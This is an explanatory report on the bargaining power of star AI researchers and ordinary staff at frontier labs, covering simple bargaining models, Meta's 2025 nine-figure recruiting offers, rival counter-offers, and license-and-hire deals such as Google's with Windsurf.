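# Bargaining power of star AI researchers and rank-and-file lab staff

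## What bargaining power is and who has it inside an AI lab

Workers have bargaining power when they can get better terms because their employer would lose more if they refused to work than if it agreed to those terms. It is very unequal among staff at the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. A few hundred researchers can negotiate pay in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The thousands of engineers and other employees are highly paid by ordinary standards, but mostly accept the terms the company offers. Since 2018, people in both groups have also tried to change what their employers do with the technology, including which military contracts they sign. The bargaining power that wins an individual researcher very high pay may not work on those decisions.

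In this report, a star researcher is someone whom rival labs bid for by name and whose departure would set back a lab's main models. Rank-and-file staff are the engineers, ordinary researchers and other employees whom the lab could replace one at a time without serious delay. Because the distinction depends on how replaceable someone is, a brilliant engineer with many equally brilliant colleagues counts as rank and file.

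### Splitting the surplus

Two quantities do most of the work. A person's outside option is the best alternative they have if talks with the present employer fail: usually a rival's offer, sometimes a start-up of their own. Their replacement cost is what the employer loses in money, time and progress when they leave, including the pay of whoever takes over. When the replacement cost exceeds the outside option, both sides gain from a deal, and the gap between the two figures is the surplus they have to divide. The simplest rule divides it evenly:

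pay = outside option + ½ × (replacement cost − outside option)

Suppose an engineer could earn $540,000 elsewhere. Her employer could hire a substitute at the same salary, but would lose another $100,000 to recruiters and a slow first few months. Her replacement cost is therefore $640,000, which is $100,000 more than she could earn elsewhere. If she and her employer split that surplus evenly, she gets $590,000. She may well produce software worth several million dollars a year, but that doesn't raise her pay, because the substitute would produce it too.

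If a researcher has an outside offer of $20 million and their exit would cost the lab $100 million, splitting the $80 million difference evenly gives the researcher $60 million. If a second lab also values the researcher at $100 million, it can keep raising its bid towards that figure. As this outside option improves, the researcher's pay rises towards $100 million.

The even split is a convention, and a side that is more patient or better informed can get more than half. In models that treat bargaining as a series of offers, a worker's outside option changes the result only if it is better than what the worker would have got without it. In both kinds of model, an employee who is easy to replace gets little more than the market wage.

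Replacement cost also depends on a person's ability to attract other staff. Amy Anton, a recruiter at the venture capital firm Lightspeed, told the Washington Post that a big name attracts other talent, in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley*. A big name who leaves can also draw colleagues away. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, recruited 20 OpenAI employees before she announced her own company, according to a May 2025 Reuters report in the Gulf Times.

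### How one person's pay reaches nine figures

The $100 million packages that Meta offered in 2025 make more sense when compared with a lab's computing budget. If a lab spends $10 billion a year on computing and a researcher makes that computing 1% more productive, the lab can get the same results for about $100 million less. The researcher is then worth about $100 million a year to the lab, not counting the revenue from a better model. With a budget of $100 billion, a 0.1% improvement would save the same amount.

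The sum rests on the generous assumptions that the computing is worth what it costs, that one person made the improvement, and that nobody else at the lab would have found it that year. If a colleague would have found it three months later, the researcher has saved the lab only three months' worth, or $25 million.

Executives do reason this way. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told The Information, a technology news site, in July 2025 that pay for the best researchers was "still quite small compared to the overall investment" in data centres. *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* (Ma, 2025) reports that Altman, who runs OpenAI, also pointed to spending on computing when he explained why the market might stay as it was. Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, compared pay with profit instead. He told the Washington Post that someone who could raise Meta's profit,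 which was $62.4 billion in 2024, by 10% would be underpaid at $100 million. He added that nobody yet knows how transformative AI will be, so it isn't obvious whether such people earn too much or too little.

The large pay gap between the best researcher and the second-best needs a separate explanation. The economist Sherwin Rosen studied the same question for performers in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). He observed very large income gaps between the first rank and the second, even where most consumers could barely tell them apart. The Minneapolis Fed summarizes his explanation in two parts. First, lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent, so hearing several mediocre singers does not add up to hearing one great one. Second, there are economies of scale in consumption, because a recording carries a single performance to millions of listeners at little extra cost.

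A training method is like a recording in this respect, because a lab that has the method can apply it to every chip it owns. If one researcher makes computing 1% more productive and a rival manages 0.9%, the difference is worth $10,000 on a university cluster that costs $10 million a year, and $10 million on a $10 billion budget. When the scale is large, Rosen's mechanism needs only a slight edge, far smaller than the one Altman described in 2023 when he wrote of researchers who are 10,000 times as effective as the average.

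It also shows that the $100 million calculation leaves out the lab's option of hiring a replacement. A lab that can easily hire the 0.9% researcher loses only $10 million a year when the 1% researcher leaves. Nine-figure pay therefore requires scarcity, with more labs bidding than there are researchers of either grade.

### How many stars there are

The best-sourced estimate of the elite group's size comes from eight people who told Reuters in 2025 that it numbered anywhere from a few dozen to around a thousand. Euronews (2026) estimated that perhaps a few hundred people can build frontier systems at scale, which is within the Reuters range and a reasonable working figure.

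Zuckerberg's numbers are smaller. In the July 2025 interview, which the technology writer M.G. Siegler quoted at more length, he spoke of competing for the top "50 or 70" researchers. Çıtak (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg says small elite teams can drive major AI breakthroughs* that by June 2026 he thought a dozen or a couple of dozen could make meaningful advances. But the second figure is an estimate of how large a team needs to be, and is little evidence of how many people could serve on one.

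Altman's estimate is orders of magnitude higher. He told CNBC in August 2025 that OpenAI could probably find "many thousands of people" capable of the work, and that there were perhaps hundreds of thousands in the world. He said some companies had simply decided to chase "a few shiny names". Both men had an interest in the answer, because Meta was paying researchers as though they were scarce and was trying to hire them from OpenAI.

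The two views can largely be reconciled, because Altman was counting people who could do the work if someone found them, while the Reuters sources were counting people whom labs already believe in. The second, smaller group is the one that matters for leverage today, because a physicist who might become a great AI researcher in two years can't help a lab with a training run next month. Labs have tried to enlarge that group. Zeki Data, a firm that tracks AI talent, told Reuters that Anthropic was hiring researchers with backgrounds in theoretical physics. If Altman is right, the premium should shrink as such people prove themselves. It had not visibly shrunk a year later, when Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) still described a small group of researchers with extraordinary pay and a choice of employers. The article also reported that some of these researchers feared the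 automation of research would eventually weaken their bargaining power.

### What everyone else earns

Ordinary pay at these companies is high enough to make it harder to judge bargaining power from pay alone. Reuters cited an average of $281,000 in salary and $261,000 in equity for top engineers at big technology companies, compared with packages of more than $10 million a year for top OpenAI researchers. Lutz (2025) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* that base salaries at Meta in 2025 were as high as $440,000 for research engineers and $480,000 for software engineers. Stock and bonuses could double or triple those amounts.

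Averages are higher still at the two leading independent labs. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million across roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal figure that Fortune (2026) repeated. Hale (2026) reported in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* that, as of November 2026, Anthropic's staff cost the company over $100,000 per person per month. Anthropic priced its initial public offering that month. EconoTimes calculated in *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) that the shares tied to staff options and stock awards were worth an average of $43.9 million across about 5,300 employees, before subtracting what option holders must pay for their shares.

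An average can be much higher than what a typical engineer gets, because a few enormous holdings can pull it up. For example, the 110 employees of OpenAI's British subsidiary received £87 million in pay and £168 million in equity for 2025, an average of about £2.3 million each. But their packages varied greatly, and the largest went to AI researchers, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Guardian report.

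High pay is also weak evidence of high bargaining power. Many employees became rich without bargaining for it, because shares their company had granted them cheaply later soared in value. The same shares can make leaving more expensive. They usually vest, or become the employee's property, over four years, and someone who quits halfway typically forfeits the rest. Jobs outside the frontier labs pay much less. *AI jobs post a median $170,500 a year*, a study of American adverts from September and October 2026 by the jobs vendor MobiusEngine, found a median of $205,000 for machine-learning engineers, though advertised pay probably misses most equity. An engineer at one frontier lab can apply to another, which is a far better outside option, but her employer can replace her, so by the formula her pay stays close to the going rate, however high that is.

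### When joining forces pays

A lab that can replace one engineer may find it very hard to replace everyone on her floor at once. Whether workers gain by bargaining together depends on how their work fits together. *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation* (Horn and Wolinsky, 1988) models this with a firm that must reach agreement with two groups of workers, who choose before the talks whether to organise jointly or separately. The groups form one union if they are substitutes in production and separate unions if they are complements.

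A simplified version with two engineers shows why. Each can cover most of the other's job, and the firm produces 100 with both, 80 with one and nothing with neither. If each negotiates alone while the other stays, each can threaten to remove only 20 of output and gets half of that, or 10. If they threaten to leave together, the whole 100 is at stake, and they get 50 between them, or 25 each.

A researcher who designs a training method and the only engineer who knows how to run it on the cluster can earn more by bargaining separately than as a pair. If the firm produces 100 with both, 20 with one and nothing with neither, each can threaten to remove 80 and, splitting that equally with the firm, gets 40. As a pair, they can threaten to remove all 100 and get 50 between them, which leaves each with 25, or 15 less. They get more separately because the firm has to pay each of them for the power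 to stop much of the same output, while a joint contract lets it pay for that power once.

| Type of worker | Output with both / one / neither | Each gets alone | Each gets as a pair | Firm keeps, separate talks | Firm keeps, joint talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 100 / 80 / 0 | 10 | 25 | 80 | 50 |
| Complements | 100 / 20 / 0 | 40 | 25 | 20 | 50 |

Under these rules, two workers gain by bargaining together whenever one alone could produce more than half of what both produce. The firm's preferences are the opposite, so it has a reason to interfere in how its staff organise, a possibility that Horn and Wolinsky also analyse.

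The example assumes that both workers have an outside option of zero, that every bargain splits the gain evenly, and that organising costs nothing. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the firm cannot hire anyone new. If the firm could replace both engineers from outside and still produce 60, they could jointly threaten a loss of only 40, and they would get 20 between them, the same as they got by negotiating separately.

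In an AI lab, the model implies that rank-and-file engineers have a financial reason to organise with one another and stars have a financial reason to stay out. Ariel Herbert-Voss, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a security start-up, told Reuters that labs pay heavily for people with "specialised and complementary expertise", and compared them to rooks and knights. Such people are complements to one another and to the engineers who run the clusters. On these numbers, a star who joined a staff-wide pay negotiation would lose money to colleagues. The model leaves out any motive besides pay, and a star who cares about how the military uses AI models might join for that reason alone.

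Wright (2000), in *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, distinguished two kinds of worker power. Associational power comes from forming collective organisations, such as unions. Structural power comes from workers' position in the economic system, and Wright counted both a tight labour market and a strategic position in a key industry as sources of it. A star's leverage is structural. An ordinary engineer has some structural power while labs are short of staff, but would need associational power to turn a whole department's absence into a threat. Schmalz (2025), in *The power resources approach*, describes a later version of the scheme that adds institutional power (roughly, rights that workers hold through law or standing agreements) and societal power (support from the public and from allies outside the workplace).

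Wright noted that structural power may influence associational power, then set the matter aside. That influence is central here, because a few stars who backed a collective demand could make it much harder to refuse. Wright also made the simplifying assumption that no worker owns stock, which fits the AI industry badly. Anthropic's staff hold stock awards worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so a policy that reduces their employer's revenue may cost them money too.

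### Pay is easier to win than policy

Employees use leverage to get private terms or to influence company policy. Private terms are what an employee gets individually, such as pay, computing resources, a team or a title. Company policy means decisions that bind the whole firm, such as which contracts it signs or which safety rules it keeps.

Stars bargain over more than money. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, told Reuters that OpenAI's 2023 offer was not his best financially, and that he chose it because the company would commit people and computing power to his work. Axios reported that top researchers also want influence over what gets built and freedom to pursue their own technical approach. Such influence is close to a say over lab policy, but a lab can usually grant it by giving one person a project, without changing how everyone else works.

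Cost is the plainest reason why a firm gives way more readily on private terms. Go back to the researcher whose exit would cost the lab $100 million and who has an outside offer of $20 million. If she worked for $20 million, the lab would be $80 million better off with her than without her, and it would rather grant any private request that costs less than $80 million than lose her. Suppose she asks it instead to turn down a contract that would earn $500 million in profit. The lab should let her go. It would take seven such researchers, all making the same demand and all believed, to put more than $500 million at risk. And if each had already bargained her pay up to $60 million, the lab would be only $40 million better off with each of them, and it would take thirteen. Pay and policy come out of the same surplus, so a star who has taken her leverage in cash has less of it left for anything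 else. (Even these head counts are too low if the researchers are complements, because the loss from each exit then overlaps with the loss from the others.)

Wright argued that workers' power hurts owners partly by limiting what they can decide on their own. Management can grant a large pay package and still make all the decisions it made before, but it gives up some control if it promises to refuse certain customers. Wright also thought that, beyond some threshold, strong worker organisations can benefit owners by helping them solve collective action problems. In AI, staff at every lab might hold their employers to a limit that no lab would keep while its rivals ignored it. That would require organisation across companies, which individual stars do not provide.

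Private terms are also easier to enforce. A researcher can put her salary in a contract and sue if it goes unpaid. She can rarely do the same with a safety rule, and management can drop the rule later, once the people who demanded it have settled in or left. Colleagues also disagree about what the company should do. It can pay two stars different salaries, but it must either sign a disputed contract or refuse it, and a second star may threaten to leave if the first gets her way.

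Four questions help to work out who had leverage in any particular dispute, and what kind:

1. Who could credibly leave or stop work? The answer depends on their outside options, on how hard they were to replace, and on whether they would have acted together.
2. What did they ask for? A demand for private terms and a demand for a change in company policy need very different amounts of leverage.
3. What did the company do? It may have changed a binding decision, or it may have offered money, a meeting or a statement of principles and kept its course.
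4. What did the action cost those who took it? Someone with three rival offers risks little by resigning, while an engineer with unvested shares, or a visa that depends on the job, can lose a great deal by signing a letter.

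## Meta's 2025 offers to elite researchers

In the summer of 2025, Meta made the largest known pay offers to AI researchers. Its Llama 4 model had been poorly received in April, and Mark Zuckerberg set out to hire the people who had built better ones. He spent months compiling what Silicon Valley called "The List", according to Dow Jones' *Mark Zuckerberg’s Secret List of Top AI Talent to Poach* (2025). He looked for candidates in research papers and discussed hundreds of them with two executives in a group chat, including whether each preferred email, text or WhatsApp. Then he wrote to them himself and invited many to his homes in Palo Alto and Lake Tahoe. Fortune (2025) reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, later said Zuckerberg had delivered home-cooked soup to researchers he was trying to recruit.

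Meta had first tried to buy whole companies. Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, turned it down, so Meta hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross. Meta made Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer as part of a $14.3 billion investment in his company, Scale AI. On June 30 Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs in a memo, which Fortune's *Key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's memo on Meta's new superintelligence AI effort* (2025) printed in full. He named eleven other recruits, seven of them from OpenAI. Gurman and Wagner (2025) reported that four of the seven (Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren) had signed on a single Friday. Meta also hired the three researchers who had opened OpenAI's Zurich office, and Ruoming Pang, who ran Apple's team for large AI models.

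Zuckerberg was less successful with the most famous researchers. Sutskever, Chen and Bill Peebles, who had co-led the team behind OpenAI's video generator Sora, all stayed where they were. Altman told his staff that Meta had had to go "quite far down their list", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). He had an obvious reason to play down the losses, and not everyone at OpenAI agreed with him. In a post that The Decoder (2025) quoted after it was deleted, OpenAI engineer Cheng Lu called the departure of the four "a huge loss" and expressed disappointment that the leadership had not kept them.

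Money was less persuasive to researchers who already had plenty of it. Woo noted in *Inside the Great AI Talent Auction* that OpenAI's valuation had risen from under $20 billion to $260 billion in four years. A person Meta had approached told her that many early employees were already financially independent. Their alternative to joining Meta was to stay at a more advanced lab, with shares worth millions. Meta had to beat both the job and the shares, which helps explain why its offers were so high.

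### The dispute over $100 million

The offers became widely known in mid-June, when Altman said on his brother's podcast that Meta was offering "a lot of people" at OpenAI signing bonuses of $100 million and even higher annual pay. Quartz's *Sam Altman says Meta is dangling $100 million signing bonuses* reported that he also said none of his best people had accepted. Taken literally, his figures come to more than $500 million per person over four years.

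Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told a staff meeting the following week that Altman was "just being dishonest", according to Entrepreneur's *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*. Bosworth implied that only a few people in very senior roles might have had such offers, and said the money was not a sign-on bonus but "all these different things". *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers* (Bort and Temkin, 2025) pointed out that most of Meta's named officers had earned between $20 million and nearly $24 million a year for years. That is $80 million to $96 million over four years, so $100 million for a senior leader would have been comparable.

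Lucas Beyer, one of the Zurich three, wrote that they "did not get 100M sign-on" and called the story fake news. His narrow denial does not rule out a large stock package, and Altman had not named the three.

Wired then reported, citing several people with direct knowledge of the deals, that Meta had offered up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year. Meta had made at least ten such offers to OpenAI employees. Some of the stock vested immediately, which made it worth about as much to a recruit as a signing bonus, so Altman and Bosworth may have been describing the same contracts in different words. They still disagreed about how many people had received such offers.

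Lutz noted that Bloomberg reported a pay package of more than $200 million over several years for Pang. Bloomberg also put his pay in the "tens of millions of dollars per year". The two figures are consistent if the package ran for about four years, at about $50 million a year.

| Source of the claim | Who got the offer | Form | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, on a podcast | "A lot of" OpenAI staff | $100 million signing bonus, plus more than that each year | Over $500 million in four years |
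| Wired, in The Decoder | At least ten OpenAI employees | Over $100 million in the first year, some stock vesting at once | Up to $300 million in four years |
| Bloomberg, in Lutz | Ruoming Pang | Package spread over several years | Over $200 million |
| Bosworth, in Bort and Temkin | A few senior leaders | A mix of components, with no sign-on bonus | About $100 million |

Wired's range is the most believable because it rests on several sources and includes the best-documented individual deal. Both executives had something to gain from their versions. The Decoder wondered whether Altman had actually heard his numbers or was trying to disrupt Zuckerberg's recruiting by pushing up the price, since a researcher who has read about $100 million may feel slighted by $20 million. Bosworth was speaking to thousands of employees who would never get such an offer. All the totals are also less certain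 than they look. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) warned that the packages often consisted largely of stock, so much of their value would vanish if Meta's share price fell.

### Two researchers who said no

The deal that fits Wired's range went to Matt Deitke, 24, who had left a doctoral programme and co-founded Vercept, a Seattle start-up whose software operates a computer for the user. Meta first offered him about $125 million in stock and cash over four years, according to a New York Times story that The Star ran as *AI researchers are negotiating US$250mil pay packages. Just like NBA stars* (2025). He declined, and Zuckerberg then met him and doubled the offer to about $250 million, with up to $100 million of it in the first year. Newser's *Bidding Wars for AI's Top Talent Would Make an NBA Star Blush* reports that Deitke asked his peers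 for advice and accepted.

Deitke's refusal didn't make him a better researcher, so Meta must have been willing to pay far more than its opening bid all along. For illustration, if he was worth $480 million to Meta and his alternative was worth $20 million, the even-split rule would give a price of $250 million. Nobody outside Meta knows what it thought he was worth. An employer that opens at half its limit keeps the difference if the candidate accepts. Deitke could risk testing Meta's limit because he had a company to go back to.

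That company, Vercept, was not worth $125 million to him on paper. It had raised $16 million in its first funding round, according to GeekWire's *Meta snags Seattle startup co-founder for Zuckerberg's elite superintelligence team*. But he told GeekWire that he loved the Vercept team and found it "incredibly hard" to leave. Such a preference strengthens a negotiator as surely as a rival bid does, if the other side believes it. He gave a much shorter account of the talks than the newspaper did, saying that Zuckerberg got in touch, they chatted, and he spoke to a few people on Meta's team and soon had an offer. He would not discuss details. Kiana Ehsani, Vercept's chief executive, wrote that the "comp rumors are true" and that she looked forward to joining him on his private island.

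Andrew Tulloch held out for longer. He had worked on machine learning at Facebook and then at OpenAI before co-founding Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati. After Murati refused to sell the company to Zuckerberg, Meta approached her staff individually and offered some of them between $200 million and more than $1 billion, according to a Wired report cited in TechRepublic's *Meta's Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025). Tulloch was the chief target. The Wall Street Journal put his offer at $1 billion, or as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years with good bonuses and share-price growth. Meta's spokesman called that account "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch declined, and at first all his colleagues did too, according to Startup Daily's *Expat Australian AI founder turns down Zuck’s $1.5 billion offer*.

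A few months later Tulloch joined Meta after all, for what a Thinking Machines spokesperson called personal reasons, according to The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch*. His final terms are not public, so his case is weaker evidence than Deitke's that refusing an offer leads to a higher one. It does suggest that a researcher loses little by refusing a bidder this eager, because the bidder may make another offer.

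The staff of Thinking Machines did not stay united either. Every employee had refused Meta in the summer of 2025, but each had decided individually and could later change their mind. By mid-January 2026 the company had also lost Barret Zoph, Luke Metz, Sam Schoenholz and two others, and Fortune (2026) observed that start-ups of this kind could not match the largest companies' pay.

### What recruits got besides money

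Storyboard18's *Meta's $250 million offer for 24-year-old AI researcher* (2025) reports that Meta promised some recruits tens of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train AI models). Without them, even a highly paid researcher can't test an idea that needs a large training run. Zuckerberg also promised direct access to himself and a "small, talent-dense" group, which Dow Jones put at roughly 50 people. In July he announced that Zhao would set the new lab's research agenda and work directly with him and Wang. According to The Decoder, some OpenAI staff still doubted that they would have as much influence at Meta as they already had.

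Recruits also compared offers and shared information about who else was going, and some members of The List reportedly formed chat groups to plan their negotiations. This removed the advantage employers usually have of knowing what everyone earns when the candidate doesn't.

Some researchers negotiated as package deals, Dow Jones reported. The Zurich three had already moved together once, from Google DeepMind to OpenAI. Researchers with complementary skills can get more by joining a new employer together. With the same numbers as before, a specialist who brings in 20 by joining alone would get 10, while two who bring in 100 by joining together would get 25 each. In Horn and Wolinsky's model, such workers do better bargaining separately, but they already work for the firm and can threaten to stop. A new employer has no output for them to interrupt.

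So the stars were able to organise, at least in small groups, and they did so to improve their private terms. None of them is publicly known to have bargained over safety. Zuckerberg did not mention safety in his founding memo, although he wrote that superintelligence was "coming into sight". A recruit may have raised it in private, but a promise that nobody else knew about would have been hard to enforce. Researchers who disliked Meta's approach to the technology could decline to join, which denied Meta their labour without making any demand of the company. According to TechRepublic, a sense of mission probably explained the refusals at Thinking Machines.

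Meta's offers included compensation for equity that recruits gave up at their old employers, so joining cost them little, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, a review of 2025 from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

### How rivals responded

OpenAI lost eight people to Meta in two weeks, according to Entrepreneur's *‘I’ll Fight to Keep Every One of You’*. On June 28 Chen wrote to staff that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". He said that he, Altman and other leaders were working around the clock to talk to those with offers. He also said OpenAI was "recalibrating comp" and looking for creative ways to reward its best people. But there were limits to what he would do to keep someone, he said, according to The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent*.

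Altman appealed to his researchers' motives, writing to them that "Missionaries will beat mercenaries," but he was also paying to keep them. Bosworth said that Altman was countering Meta's offers, and Dow Jones described the counter-offers as impressive packages. Researchers could therefore gain from Meta's interest even if they didn't want to join. Chen said in December that Meta had pursued half of his direct reports and had $10 billion to spend on talent. That figure comes from a rival, but it isn't absurd, since it would give each member of a 50-person team $200 million, about what Pang reportedly got.

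Apple let Pang leave rather than counter Meta's offer, which exceeded what Apple paid any of its leaders except the chief executive. Matching the offer would have cost Apple far more than one salary if every executive who ranked above Pang had then asked for a rise. OpenAI, which had many very rich researchers, faced a milder form of this problem.

### Whether ordinary pay rose

The clearest gains for staff who were not stars came at OpenAI. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* cites Wall Street Journal reporting that, by the end of 2025, the company had given retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million and sped up vesting for new employees. The top bonus was much smaller than Meta's offers, but nearly three times the average annual pay Reuters reported for top engineers at big technology companies.

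Stars alone can't account for OpenAI's average stock-based pay of $1.5 million in 2025. Across 4,000 employees, that average implies a total of $6 billion. If 200 stars had received $10 million each, the other 3,800 people would still have averaged about $1.05 million. Meta's raid was probably one cause of the high pay, but OpenAI's valuation was also rising fast and other labs were hiring, so the raid's effect is hard to isolate.

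Faster vesting may have mattered as much as the bonuses, because it made an engineer's threat to leave more credible. OpenAI evidently thought attracting new staff was worth giving engineers that bargaining power.

Outside OpenAI, the evidence is thinner. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, also from DeepLearning.AI, credited Meta's hiring spree with pushing up AI engineers' salaries across the industry, but nearly all the examples in the press are of people rival labs were bidding for individually. Research scientists at Meta earned between $305,000 and $581,000 in 2025, with a median of about $400,000. Pang's reported package of $50 million a year would pay for 125 people at that median. A comparison of pay for the same ordinary jobs before and after the spree would settle the question, but most published figures cover only one point in time.

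### Whom Meta cut

In October 2025, while Zuckerberg was still hiring stars, Meta cut roughly 600 jobs from its superintelligence division. The cuts affected FAIR, its long-established research group, and AI product and infrastructure teams. Meta spared TBD Lab, the small core group where it had put its most expensive recruits.

Saving money can hardly have been the main reason. If the 600 employees cost $500,000 each a year, they cost $300 million in total, about as much as six people on Pang's reported terms. Meta planned to spend at least $64 billion on data centres that year. Wang told staff that a smaller organisation would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. If he was right, the division would work better without these employees, so they had almost no bargaining power.

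Many of FAIR's scientists would have been stars by academic standards, but their work had moved away from the models on which Zuckerberg was staking the company. A researcher's leverage depends on her employer's current plans as well as her talent, and Meta had changed its plans within a few months.

Meta laid off about 700 more people in March 2026. Most worked in Reality Labs, which makes its virtual-reality products, so the layoffs are weaker evidence about AI staff. Meta was rewarding its top executives at the time, according to a New York Times report summarized in Goldman (2026), *Inside Meta's chaotic AI boomtown in rural Louisiana*.

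### Who stayed, and what Meta got

The first departures came within weeks. Meta confirmed in The Verge's *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* that Ethan Knight had left TBD Lab less than a month after joining. The Decoder (2025) reported that he and Avi Verma both returned to OpenAI, their former employer. According to Meta, Verma had never started work in the core lab. Star researchers take little risk in trying a new job if their former employer will rehire them.

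Most of the leaders stayed longer. In January 2026, Gross was helping to lead Meta's data-centre programme and Nat Friedman, who had joined with him, was head of products, according to Fortune (2026). Wang was still running the AI effort in August. Pang had left by then, and Yu announced that month that he was leaving after 14 months at Meta to found a company, according to a Chinese report, 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026).

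Starting in April 2026, Yu's team released Muse Spark, the lab's first model built to reason over images as well as text, and models that generate images and video. In September, Meta launched a family of open-source models and an assistant, also under the Muse name. Zuckerberg had given himself "the next year or so" to reach the frontier, and the first of these models came out about ten months after his memo. It is uncertain how much of this progress was due to the nine-figure recruits, because Zuckerberg also gave them far more computing power than Meta's earlier teams had.

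News of Tulloch's departure came out the day after the September launch became public. Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that he had put off leaving until the launch succeeded. He had been at Meta for less than a year, so if the disputed $1.5 billion package was real and vested evenly over six years, he gave up more than five-sixths of it. The packages Wired reported would have given recruits less reason to stay. Someone with $300 million over four years, including $100 million in the first, could leave after a quarter of the term with a third of the money. Large early payments helped Meta win recruits but also reduced the amount they would lose by leaving.

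Meta kept hiring from the same small pool of researchers. In August 2026 it recruited Luke Metz, who had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024 and returned earlier in 2026 (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*).

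## Deals that hire a start-up's leaders and license its technology

Meta recruited most of its researchers one at a time, but a large firm can also take a start-up's best people in a single transaction, by paying to license the start-up's technology and offering jobs to chosen staff. Such a license-and-hire deal, often called a reverse acqui-hire, leaves the start-up legally independent. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have all made such deals since 2024, at prices of up to $20 billion. The people the buyer wants have enormous leverage during negotiations, and the outcome shows how much that leverage benefits the colleagues who helped build the company.

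### How the deal works

In an ordinary purchase, the buyer pays for the start-up's shares, and everyone who holds the same class of share gets the same price. A founder who bargains for a higher price therefore also raises it for the engineers. Investors often hold a separate class that entitles them to their money back first. The buyer usually converts unvested shares into its own stock, and some employment contracts speed up vesting when the company changes hands.

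A license-and-hire deal has four steps:

1. The buyer pays the start-up a fee for the right to use its technology. The licence is usually non-exclusive, so the start-up can sell it to others too.
2. The buyer offers jobs to the people it wants. They resign from the start-up and sign new contracts, with new pay and new stock.
3. The start-up's board passes most of the fee on to shareholders. When Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million in 2024 and hired most of its staff, some investors got back 1.5 times what they had put in, according to a Reuters report quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* (2025).
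4. The remaining staff carry on under a new chief executive, with the brand, the customers and whatever cash the board kept back.

Buyers like this structure partly because it can avoid the merger review that may delay a purchase. US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Nvidia that it had acquired the chip start-up Groq "in all but name". An Nvidia spokesperson had already said "We haven't acquired Groq", according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Pays $6 Billion to License Poolside AI Model-Development Software*.

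Denying that the deal is an acquisition can be expensive for employees. Peter Walker runs the insights team at Carta, a company that helps start-ups manage their shares. The day after Google's Windsurf deal, he pointed out in *Did Windsurf Employees Get Screwed by the Google Deal* (Walker, 2025) that many start-up staff hold options rather than shares. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. It has to vest, and the employee then has to exercise it (pay the price) before she owns a share that can earn dividends. Most agreements speed up vesting if another company acquires the start-up, but a license-and-hire deal is explicitly not an acquisition.

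If a buyer pays $2 billion for a start-up with 100 million shares, each share is worth $20. An engineer with options to buy 40,000 shares at $1 each, half of them vested, makes $380,000 on the vested half. The other half become $380,000 of the buyer's stock, which she earns by staying.

Now suppose the buyer pays the same $2 billion as a licence fee, and the board distributes $1.9 billion and keeps $100 million. Each share receives a $19 dividend and is then worth about $1. If the engineer exercised her vested options beforehand, she still makes $380,000 on them. If she didn't, she gets no dividend, and her options let her pay $1 for a share worth about $1. Her unvested options are worthless either way. A board can prevent this by paying option holders as though they owned shares, or by lowering the exercise price, but she depends on the board's willingness.

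The structure also separates the founders' interests from those of their staff. A founder who owns 10% of the company gets $10 million if the buyer adds $100 million to the licence fee, but gets the full $100 million if the buyer adds it to the founder's pay package instead. Investors can resist because they usually have seats on the board, which must approve the licence. An ordinary engineer has no board seat and no offer from the buyer, so she can't hold up the deal.

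### Windsurf

OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy Windsurf, which was founded in 2021 and makes an AI coding assistant, for about $3 billion. On July 11, Fortune (2025) reported that the exclusivity period had run out before the deal closed. Google announced the same day that it was hiring Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and a small group of staff for Google DeepMind. Bloomberg Law's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025) reported that Google was paying about $2.4 billion for the people and a licence to Windsurf's technology, and was taking no stake in the company.

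TechCrunch reported on August 1 that investors got about half of the money and the roughly 40 people Google hired got the other half, much of which went to the two founders. About 200 employees stayed at Windsurf, which still had more than $100 million.

The 40 recruits therefore got an average of $30 million each. The cash left in the company came to about $500,000 for each of the 200 others, one-sixtieth as much. Neither average describes what a typical person received. If the founders took half of the recruits' $1.2 billion, the other 38 averaged less than $16 million. Some of those recruits also had to restart vesting, so an engineer who had nearly earned her Windsurf shares might have to work several more years to own their replacement. Google wanted to hire her, but she evidently had less leverage than the founders.

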